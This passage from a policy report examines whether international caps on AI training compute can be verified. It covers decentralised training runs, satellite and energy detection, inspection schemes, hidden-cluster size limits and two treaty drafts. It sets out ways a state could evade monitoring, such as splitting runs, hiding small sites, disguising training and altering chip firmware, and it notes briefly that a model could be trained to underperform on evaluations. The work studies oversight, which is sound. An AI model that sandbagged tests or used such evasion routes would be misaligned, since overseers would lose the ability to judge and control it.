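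In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both techniques to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join or leave during the run. Each participant trained for 30 updates and then sent a summary of how its weights had changed.

To keep the summary short, the participants divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, which cut a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participants recorded what they left out and carried most of it over to later messages. A full set of changes would have been about 288 gigabytes and taken nearly 11 hours to upload at 60 megabits per second. The compressed set was about 2 gigabytes, which would take less than five minutes at the same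 speed.

The resulting model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models also differed in their data and training methods.

Consumer graphics cards, which Shavit's system does not cover, can also be used in training runs. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, most with such cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

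These runs are still small. By the six-operations rule, the Covenant run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations and the *Agora* run about 2.6 × 10²². Grok 4's training run, which Epoch AI considered the largest of 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶, about a thousand times as many as the Covenant run.

Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional ones. If both rates continued, the two would meet after about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely within the decade, because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. It judged that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, using two earlier projects as guides:

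- **Folding@home:** At its peak, this volunteer network for simulating proteins had enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.
- **Bitcoin:** The network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips and a site to house them would allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁷.

Training also becomes less efficient as more sites join. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that a run spread over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

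The gap between distributed networks and frontier training runs is only limited reassurance for someone enforcing a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, because a network the size of Folding@home could use twice that much compute. A network that had to recruit strangers could hardly do this in secret, but an open project in a country outside the treaty would have no reason to hide.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from large companies that connect several of their own data centres. The companies face much lower barriers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. NVIDIA has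 already tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

In that plan every site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, so spreading the run would not hide it. A run just above a treaty's limit would be easier to hide. Performing 10²⁶ operations in a year takes about 7,900 H100s at 40% efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a state that splits a run over 20 data centres, and judges that the state could afford the 30% extra cost. If the extra money went on chips, each site would hold about 515 H100s and draw roughly two-thirds of a megawatt before cooling.

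The evidence therefore weakens the assumption that large training runs need a few big sites, especially for a major power, which has the engineers, private fibre and spare buildings to split a run. If the cap were low, a small state that obtained the chips could also split a run of about that size. Companies could too, though more employees would know about it. Registered chips would still record snapshots of the model's weights wherever they were, so splitting a run mainly defeats inspectors who search for buildings.

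### What outsiders can see

The largest data centres are easy to spot. When Epoch AI published its 10-gigawatt plan, xAI's Colossus in Memphis drew 350 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, drew 240, with plans for more than a gigawatt at each. Only a few industrial plants use that much. Epoch AI tracks such sites through commercial satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside.

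An outsider can use an estimate of a site's power supply to calculate the most training it could do. If eight H100s draw 10.2 kilowatts and no power goes to cooling, 240 megawatts could supply at most about 188,000 H100s. That many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. The estimate depends on the type of chip, since newer ones perform more operations per watt.

Less is known about China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its database, compiled from public information, covered only 10 to 20% of China's total computing power. Some of the gap is due to smaller machines that a list of supercomputers leaves out, not to secrecy. But China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main international ranking, in 2022, and export controls have given owners of smuggled chips a reason not to disclose them. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than is public.

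Governments can also ask for information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. An inspector could check these figures against customs records and electricity bills, though a government that is itself cheating could falsify all three.

These observations strengthen the case for remote monitoring of companies and small states that try to build a frontier-sized cluster. A 300-megawatt site would stand out in a small country and be difficult for a private firm to explain, but in the United States or China it would be one of many. Satellites are of little use against anyone if the cap is near 10²⁵ operations, because 800 H100s can perform that many in a year on about one megawatt.

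### The frontier reply and the falling cap

Defenders of compute governance can answer much of this by pointing out that the biggest developers keep building larger clusters. Epoch AI expects these developers to keep preferring efficient data centres to training over the internet. Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Anyone who wants to stop the next and most capable generation of models can therefore watch a small number of owners and sites, so the assumptions of 2023 have held up well for that purpose.

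A treaty cap, however, is usually meant to stop AI from reaching a fixed level of capability. Yudkowsky recognised in March 2023 that such a cap has to fall when algorithms improve.

Suppose governments agree on a cap of 10²⁵ operations because they believe a certain dangerous capability lies just above it. If the compute required halves every eight months, the cap after *t* months must be

10²⁵ × 2^(−*t*/8)

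After two years the cap has halved three times, to an eighth of its original level. After four years it is down to a sixty-fourth. The table gives the cap for this rate and for both ends of the range that Ho and colleagues estimated. The figures in brackets show the number of H100s that could perform that many operations in a year at 40% efficiency.

| Time since the agreement | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
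|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁵ (790) | 10²⁵ (790) | 10²⁵ (790) |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10²⁴ (240) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ (99) | 3.6 × 10²³ (28) |
| 4 years | 9.3 × 10²³ (74) | 1.6 × 10²³ (12) | 1.3 × 10²² (1) |

At the middle rate, the cap would drop below the size of the Covenant run in just under three years, even if decentralised training made no further progress. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling each year, Shavit's sampling formula would require 72 times as many inspections after two years, because the lower cap would multiply the number by eight and the larger stock would multiply it by nine.

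Algorithms might improve more slowly under a treaty, because researchers discover better ones partly by running large experiments, which a cap would restrict. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the gains shrink at small scale. Governments could keep the cap effective for even longer by keeping new methods secret or restricting research, but that would mean controlling ideas, which compute governance was supposed to make unnecessary.

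## Surveys of verification methods and expert interviews

From August 2024 onwards, researchers put less weight on any single design like Shavit's and began to catalogue methods that could cover one another's gaps. A state could avoid satellite detection by hiding 800 chips in an ordinary building, and could keep them out of the chip directory by smuggling them in. But it would still have to pay for the chips, power them and employ people who know what they are for, and each of these could expose it.

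### Ten methods, sorted by the access they need

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) published the first of these catalogues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They looked for ways to detect forbidden training runs and forbidden data centres, and wanted reliable warnings before the cheating state had gained a meaningful advantage. They sorted ten methods by what the suspected state would have to accept.

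Five methods need little or no consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. The authors called this group national technical means, using the term more broadly than the nuclear treaties do.

With energy monitoring, for example, a government measures the electricity reaching a site, or obtains the figure through spying, and converts the figure into an amount of computation. For H100s with the power draw and 40% efficiency given earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 8.9 gigawatt-hours. If a site has used twice the electricity its declared jobs would need, the government has reason to investigate. The government also has to know which chips are inside, because chips two years newer do roughly two and a half times as much computation with the same electricity. Wasil and colleagues accepted that such coarse readings might reveal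 only large violations.

A state could disguise a data centre as another energy-intensive business, or build it inside a power station. The paper proposed comparing the energy figures with customs records, because a surge of imported servers into the same region would be hard to explain. This works against a country that imports its chips, but the more chips China makes, the less its customs records will show. For that case the paper proposed inspecting China's chip factories, which requires China's consent.

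Three methods depend on visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, calculate the site's total computing speed, look for tampering and examine records of large training runs. They might live on site or arrive at short notice. Wasil and colleagues noted that these visits probably could not detect forbidden training unless the chips kept activity logs of the kind Shavit had proposed.

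The host might hide undeclared servers before the inspectors arrive, or falsify the logs. The authors suggest using tips from whistleblowers to direct inspectors, and location signals from the chips to check the inventory. Governments could set up a whistleblower scheme now, but the location signals need new hardware.

The last two methods are chip location tracking and chip-based reporting, and both require rules on how companies make chips. In chip-based reporting, the firmware raises an alarm if the owner links too many chips together or runs a forbidden operation. The authors chose firmware because normally only the chipmaker writes it, and they cited NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining as the closest precedent.

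An owner could alter the firmware, or spread a training run across chips so that no group sets off the alarm. The proposed remedy is to have an alarm trigger an inspection. That deals with false alarms, but an altered chip would not raise an alarm at all. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine some chips that had raised no alarm, as Shavit had planned.

Wasil and colleagues compared the ten methods to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The comparison is fair for a state that accepts all ten, but only five remain if a state refuses visits and special hardware. Wasil and colleagues admitted that those five are poor at finding forbidden software or determined concealment.

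### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Three months later Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They considered a much tougher opponent than most earlier researchers had, a leading government with physical access to its own chips and billions of dollars to spend on cheating. They wanted verification and enforcement to make a violation many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long. They also assumed that governments would want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted security after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

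Scher and Thiergart organised dozens of methods around three goals. For each goal they found that people with enough access could do some of the work of technology that does not exist yet:

| Goal | What people with access could do | Technology that would need less access | Estimated time to design and introduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Count chips, check identifiers, install cameras, watch the exits | Chips that prove where they are | 2–4 years |
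| Show that known chips are not doing a large training run | Read the code, or limit the connections between groups of chips | Re-running parts of declared jobs in a shared cluster | 1–5 years |
| | | Tamper-proof monitors attached to the chips | 2–5 years |
| Certify tests of a model | Watch the developer run the tests | Protected chips that prove the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years |

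Each state would declare its data centres to show where its chips were, and inspectors would check a random sample of the chips in them. Cameras and guarded exits would show that no chips had left. Scher and Thiergart suggested gathering the chips in a few large data centres, where their owners could keep using them remotely. They thought new chips would be easier to track than old ones, because the new chips came from fewer than 20 factories.

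They advised governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they judged that a state could hide it. The United States alone has around a hundred naval reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more. Searching for buildings would also turn up many sites unrelated to AI, since AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity.

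The second goal, showing what known chips are doing, is harder. They thought the most promising short-term method was to limit the connections between groups of chips. This is the fixed set described earlier, but imposed through network equipment, so it works with existing chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have an outside connection fast enough for answering questions in text but too slow for the groups to share a training run. Inspectors would check the equipment and use cameras to make sure nobody changed it, without ever seeing any code.

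If each of the 128 chips writes 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the group needs an outgoing connection of about 4 megabits per second. Over that connection, a full set of weight changes from the Covenant run described earlier would take six and a half days to send, but the compressed set would take 65 minutes. If the groups trained for a day between exchanges, they would spend less than 5% of their time sending, although such rare exchanges would probably produce a worse model. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that progress in distributed training might defeat the method, and much of that progress has since happened. The limit also hinders lawful work with images and video, which need faster connections than text.

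They suggested another way to recognise a chip's work from outside. An inspector reads the code of an approved job once and records the chips' power use and network traffic while it runs. After that, the inspector checks only the readings and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes. Without that first look at the code, they thought, a state could disguise training as ordinary use by slowing the training by perhaps 20%, a delay the state could easily tolerate.

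The third goal concerns evaluations, which test what a model can do. They would matter more if compute became a worse guide to capability, though they do not check a compute cap. An evaluator must know that the tested model is the one in use, and the test must not leak either side's secrets. A protected area of the chip could produce a hash of the weights during the test and again when the model is in use, and matching hashes would show that the models are the same. Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory. But when they wrote, the H100's protected mode worked only on single chips, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a powerful state.

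Inspectors could watch the tests instead, but the tests themselves may still be bad, and neither inspectors nor better chips would fix that. A developer can train a model to underperform, and evaluators may not know the best way to draw out its abilities.

Access can best replace technology for counting chips, which is also the goal that needs new technology least. Inspectors need to see little more than identifiers, and nuclear inspections provide a good precedent. Access works much less well for finding out what the chips have computed. Reading the code would settle that question, but Scher and Thiergart wrote that in some futures a government might guard its model weights and code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They liked limits on connections because these avoid the problem of secrecy, but better training methods may make such limits ineffective.

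The times in the table are weak evidence. The authors called them quick, preliminary estimates, had low confidence in most of them, and made very optimistic assumptions about political will. They rated most of the unfinished technologies "medium" in feasibility, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary innovations in a year. No government has made such an effort, so the fact that many of these devices were still prototypes in 2026 neither confirms nor refutes the estimates.

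### Six layers of verification

Baker returned to the subject in July 2025 with four co-authors, two of whom had written earlier studies of compute governance. Their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

The authors divided verification into two tasks. A checker has to establish that the declared uses of AI chips were what the owner claims, and that there were no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. They then described six layers, each of which could in principle do both:

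- **Security features in the chip:** The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis.
- **Network taps:** A device that both sides have examined copies the data passing between chips. A trusted computer then checks whether the declared job would have produced that traffic.
- **Analog sensors:** Instruments such as power meters provide an estimate of how much the chips computed in total. The checker confirms the declared jobs, partly by re-running pieces of them, and sees whether they add up to that total.
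- **Whistleblower programmes:** Employees can report a violation safely and have a reason to do so.
- **Interviews:** Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence:** Governments use spies, intercepted communications and hacking.

Each of the six layers is meant to be a complete check if fully built, whereas the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues had listed a year earlier were partial and had to fill one another's gaps. Satellite images, a main method in 2024, had become a supplement.

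At the sensor layer, such a check would have to be very accurate. Amazon's 20,000 H100s, at 40% efficiency, perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a forbidden run of 10²⁵ would be only 4% of the total. A 5% error in the power readings could hide it. At a site ten times as large, the accounts would need to be accurate to better than 0.4%.

Even honest declarations may not match the number of operations the chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this saves memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat could hide other work in the difference. Baker's group proposed ways to account for these repeated operations, but still listed predicting a given job's power use as an open problem.

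The three layers that depend on people need no new devices. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million out of a $415 million settlement. An engineer on a secret government project faces much greater danger, so Scher and Thiergart suggested guarantees of asylum. Regular in-person interviews would also give frightened employees a chance to speak. But Baker and his co-authors admitted that how well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

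The authors called the six layers "largely independent". That description fits the chips and the whistleblowers, which would fail for different reasons, but it is less convincing within each half of the list. A government that gives its secret project to a few dozen loyal engineers in an isolated town weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and makes spying harder too. Network taps and analog sensors are both likely to need a trusted cluster to analyse the data. If rivals cannot agree on one, as Shavit feared, both layers are weakened.

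*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that until then determined states could probably get around the technical layers of verification. A compute cap agreed today would therefore have to rely on information from staff and intelligence agencies, and the paper rates the effectiveness of both as unclear.

### Which agreements states could verify today

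The same month, a group of 27 authors led from the University of Oxford published a longer study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.). They made four assumptions that work against their own conclusion: that developers can train models across many scattered data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate that work too.

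These assumptions are much better for a treaty than those of 2023. Covenant-72B has made scattered training look more realistic, and a verification scheme that works under all four conditions should also work under easier ones.

Their summary says that states could verify many AI agreements today, but a compute cap is not among them. States can already verify that they have pooled money or chips for a common project, for example, and they can share knowledge about risks if they accept that somebody may misuse it. For agreements to regulate computation in data centres, which include compute caps, the authors answered "No" if states tried today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort.

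Harack and colleagues explained the difference by the fact that one government cannot reliably see what another's computers are doing. Satellites and spies can reveal roughly how much a state has invested, but the state itself must help to prove what its chips have computed. Under one scheme, both sides would install simple, special-purpose monitoring devices in their data centres and build another data centre that each had checked. The devices' data could be analysed there without exposing either side's secrets. This shared data centre is a larger version of Shavit's trusted cluster, and the five years include the time to build it.

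### How small a hidden site can be

None of these studies gives the size at which each method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, took up this question in *How to Catch a GPU*. They split the problem into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure new chips are monitored, and finding chips that are already hidden.

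They argued that the first two tasks stay manageable as the cap falls. If inspectors cannot be sure what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut, and if governments lose track of new chips, they can halt the few factories that make them. The argument holds as engineering, but the two authors left politics, law and cost out of their analysis. A government would hardly switch off a data centre its economy relied on because a foreign inspector had doubts.

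Finding hidden chips gets harder as the site gets smaller, mainly because large data centres need unusual cooling equipment:

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling outside the building | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Very unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same |
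| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | The whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s could occupy about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would attract attention. Electricity records are of limited help even at this size, because the United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and many factories also draw steady power all day.

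Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimated that detection fails below about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide the site. Most of the evidence for this figure comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence of where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten warned that their estimate rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

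They also concluded that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They based a rough upper limit on figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. They supposed that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If one owner had all of these, which is unlikely, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days.

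In the forum post *Is a pause enforceable?*, Otto [Barten] and Koopmanschap (2026) summarised the paper, writing that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. They added that concealment might raise this number. But a state that breaks a treaty will almost certainly try to conceal it, so the figure that matters is the one for hidden sites, which is up to ten times as high.

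Neither figure helps much with a low cap. At 40% efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to perform 10²⁶. About 800 H100s could pass 10²⁵ in a year, and they would fit in a site of the size that Clymer's program missed. To enforce such a cap, inspectors would have to know where chips went after leaving the factory, as Scher and Thiergart had advised.

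### Where the studies agree and differ

By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, all four earlier studies include on-site inspectors, inspections at short notice, satellites, a chip registry and protection for whistleblowers. They differ more on how much would work now:

| Study | Usable now or soon | Still needs research | Size of violation or hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Whistleblowers, satellites, customs and financial records | Location tracking and reporting by chips; some hardware may take several years | Energy readings may catch only large violations |
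| Scher and Thiergart | Counting chips, cameras, limits on connections | Re-running jobs and tamper-proof monitors, up to 5 years | A state can hide 5,000 chips; sites above 50,000 may be detectable |
| Baker and his co-authors | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | All three technical layers | Covers thousands of chips used for months |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to share or pool resources | Limits on computing in data centres, about 5 years | Assumes that small data centres matter |
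| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chip tracking, and shutdown as a last resort | Finding small hidden sites | About 10,000 H100s, or up to 100,000 if concealed |

The clearest disagreement is about what a treaty could do in its first year. Scher and Thiergart thought verification of many agreements would probably be feasible even if governments needed it very soon, provided they allowed enough access. Harack and colleagues thought limits on data-centre computing could not be verified yet. They differ largely because they make different assumptions about politics. One is that governments may admit inspectors who read code if there is a worldwide sense of emergency. The other is that armies using AI for secret work will refuse such inspectors, which seems closer to present conditions. A disaster might change those conditions, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons.

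The agreement among the five studies is less impressive than their number suggests, because many of the same people worked on them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's 2025 report and the Oxford study, which Scher also co-wrote. Wasil's group thanked Baker for suggestions, and one of its members, Peter Barnett, gave Scher and Thiergart feedback or advice, as did Baker, Harack and Clymer. Lennart Heim, who had worked with Sastry on the case for governing compute, advised Scher and Thiergart and then joined Baker's group. Koopmanschap and Barten appear on none of the other four studies, but they took their division of the problem from a later treaty draft by Scher and others. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but an error in a shared assumption could pass unnoticed from one study to the next.

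### What reviews and interviews can establish

A literature review can show which methods exist, where governments have used something similar, how a cheat might respond and what researchers have neglected. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted eight proposals into their three tasks and found that researchers had given most attention to chips already under supervision and less to hidden ones. Wasil and colleagues, who combined reading with informal interviews, said that their search was not systematic, so readers cannot judge a method's value by its absence from their list.

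Interviews can bring in unpublished knowledge, such as how engineers protect a chip's signing key, and an expert may spot a flaw that the authors missed. But even if all 18 people whom Baker's group interviewed had considered network taps practical, that would still be only their opinion, because nobody had yet tested the device against a hostile government. Many of them had probably read the same papers, too. None of the five studies measured *p*, the chance of catching a forbidden run in time, which the earlier example of two states depends on.

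As a first step towards finding out, Wasil and colleagues suggested an exercise on paper. One team would plan how to hide a training run or a data centre, another would choose methods to catch it, and the first would then look for a way around those methods. Baker's group also wanted companies and intelligence agencies to attack the proposed systems, and called for pilot programmes. If a friendly government hid 20 small clusters around its own country and inspectors found 15 of them within a month, negotiators would have their first measured value of *p* for sites of that size.

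## Treaty drafts: what they took from the research and which gaps they admitted

Anyone drafting a treaty had to settle hard questions that researchers could leave open. In November 2023, months before the first survey of verification methods, Miotti (2023), who worked at the AI company Conjecture, published a complete draft written with Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a much longer one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at every mental task.) Both drafts set the cap at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure in most of the examples above, but they differ in almost everything else.

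Miotti took some of his principles from a related blueprint of 2023, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, and from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Another related proposal, *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, followed by permanent international institutions. The table compares the texts of 2023 and 2025, which show most clearly what changed after the research appeared.

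| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap** | 10²⁴ operations, with regulation from 10²¹ | 10²⁴ for new models, 10²³ for further training of old ones, with approval needed from 10²² |
| **Verification** | States report their own hardware and promise to negotiate inspections (Articles V and VI) | Chip register, monitored factories, inspectors in data centres, interviews, challenge inspections (Articles IV to X) |
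| **Response to violations** | Report to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort (Articles XI and XII) |
| **Leaving** | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, after giving up all large chip clusters |
| **Research cited** | Proposals for international institutions, but no work on verification | The surveys by Scher and Thiergart, Baker's group, and Harack and colleagues; chip studies by CNAS and RAND |
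| **Gaps admitted** | Thresholds are "imperfect proxies" and must fall; the agency does not exist yet | No political will; thresholds are guesses; small clusters and secret research are hard to find; better algorithms could defeat the agreement |

### The treaty of 2023, article by article

Article II bans AI systems above the higher threshold and requires states to regulate those above the lower one. The ban covers development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, by armies as well as companies. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the higher threshold, so a government that ratified the treaty would have had to make OpenAI withdraw the model and delete its weights. Scher and colleagues avoided this by banning only new training, so people could keep using existing models.

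Miotti defined a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, which left a large loophole. Developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so an enormous run might contain hardly any FLOP if the definition is read literally. Scher and colleagues closed the loophole by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

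At the 40% efficiency used earlier, one H100 would reach the lower threshold of 10²¹ operations in about a month. The treaty defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can build a system above that threshold, so the term must cover nearly every data-centre AI chip. But Article V requires states to report only "large concentrations" of this hardware and gives no figure. About 80 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container, could break the 10²⁴ ban within a year. Unless "large" means fewer than 80 chips, a state could meet its reporting obligations and still hide a forbidden run.

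Article V also requires the reports to make possible comprehensive verification of declared sites and detection of secret ones. A state's own report can't reveal a site the state has left out, so somebody else would have to look for it. The parties agree that independent evaluators need a protocol for investigations on their territory, but promise only to negotiate one in good faith. Article VI contains a similar promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspection for later, but it could assign them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for more than a decade.

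Article IV requires each state to have an emergency plan for detecting and halting dangerous development, for example by stopping a training run just before or after it crosses the threshold, and to test the plan regularly. Such tests would show that a government can stop its own companies, but not that it wants to, and they wouldn't protect against a run that the government itself had ordered.

The planned agency would adjust the thresholds and study highly powerful AI, and it could lift the moratorium once it knew how to build such systems safely. *Taking control* (2023), the policy paper that Miotti and Wasil published alongside the treaty, proposed that an international consortium enforce the cap. In the online discussion *international treaty for global compute caps*, one reader noticed that the treaty did not exempt such a consortium from the cap and thought it should not. The reader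 argued that if nobody knows how to build the technology safely, it does not matter who builds it. The treaty directs the agency to research highly powerful systems but does not specify whether the agency may train one.

Any two states could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, so it might begin without the United States or China. Willing governments could then start early and gain experience with inspections. But two countries without large AI companies would have nothing to verify, and the cap would not apply to anyone who could exceed it.

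### The agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues gave the central role to the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections and keep the register of chips. Many existing models already exceed their cap on training compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and they counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. They chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms would make later models trained at the same scale more capable.

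The limit of 10²³ on further training deals with models whose weights are already public. Governments can't recall those weights, but a large modification still takes many chips, and inspectors might notice them.

Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to give the technical body the code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, but American companies would still have to let Chinese officials examine their work, and vice versa.

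The chip rules reach further down than those in any of the surveys. Every cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few individuals own that many and because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the cap. Their plan registers the largest clusters first:

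| Cluster size in H100s | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | Planned deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Those times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency, a faster rate than in the earlier examples. Each deadline falls about when a cluster of that size, started on the first day, could complete a forbidden run. The logic is good, but it conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, including the smallest.

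The schedule also depends on finding the large sites almost immediately. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten later concluded that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 would reach the cap in little more than a day, so the evidence does not fully support the draft on this point.

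A cheat might instead divide its chips into sets of 16. Ten such sets working together could reach the cap in about 73 days. The agreement forbids owners from combining small sets or moving them around to avoid monitoring, and it limits their total memory to make distributed training harder. It would have required every participant in the Covenant run described earlier to register, because the minimum for taking part was eight B200s, which have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s. *Agora* contributors with consumer cards would not have had to register. Below 16 H100s, the agreement relies mainly on sales records, informers and the difficulty of training across many small sets.

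Article VII lists ways to check what registered chips are doing, including inspectors, cameras, power and network sensors, limits on the connections between chips, and re-running declared jobs. If none of these gives enough assurance, the owner must turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This clause does more than any other to make up for unfinished research. Even if nobody invents a good monitoring device, the cap can still be enforced at a declared site, but it will be expensive because chips that nobody can check will stand idle.

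Scher was one of the 27 people behind the Oxford study, which said that states could not yet verify limits on computing in data centres. Four months later, he and his colleagues called their agreement "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it at once. The clause explains how both statements can be true, provided governments are willing to shut down whatever they cannot verify. Few would shut down the computing that their banks, hospitals or armed forces use, so the second statement assumes a great deal of political will.

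For sensitive sites such as military data centres, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Armies would probably insist on this, but it gives the lightest inspection to the places where a government would most naturally put a secret project. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might consider the difference in treatment unfair.

They justify the scheme on the grounds that frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but their cap is so far below the frontier that 100 H100s could exceed it in four months. Under Shavit's model, enforcing a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP by random sampling would take about 1.5 million chip inspections a year, given the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025. This helps explain why they preferred to gather the chips in a limited number of places and keep inspectors there.

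The most detailed draft of a compute cap would also restrict research, even though ideas had seemed harder to govern than compute. Its drafters estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would weaken the cap over time. Article VIII therefore covers research into better training methods, more efficient chips and techniques for training outside monitored facilities. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. The drafters put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred people essential to frontier work. They conceded that a small group with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

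### How much the drafters owed to the research

Miotti's draft treaty of November 2023 shows no sign that verification research had turned the cap from a demand into an enforceable proposal. It cites neither Shavit nor Baker, though both had published by April, and its articles on verification contain nothing that required their work. The introduction relies on warnings from scientists, testimony to the US Senate, and the UN Secretary-General's support for an AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. For the institutions, Miotti cites papers on how to organise an international body, and some of the researchers who wrote them later worked on verification.

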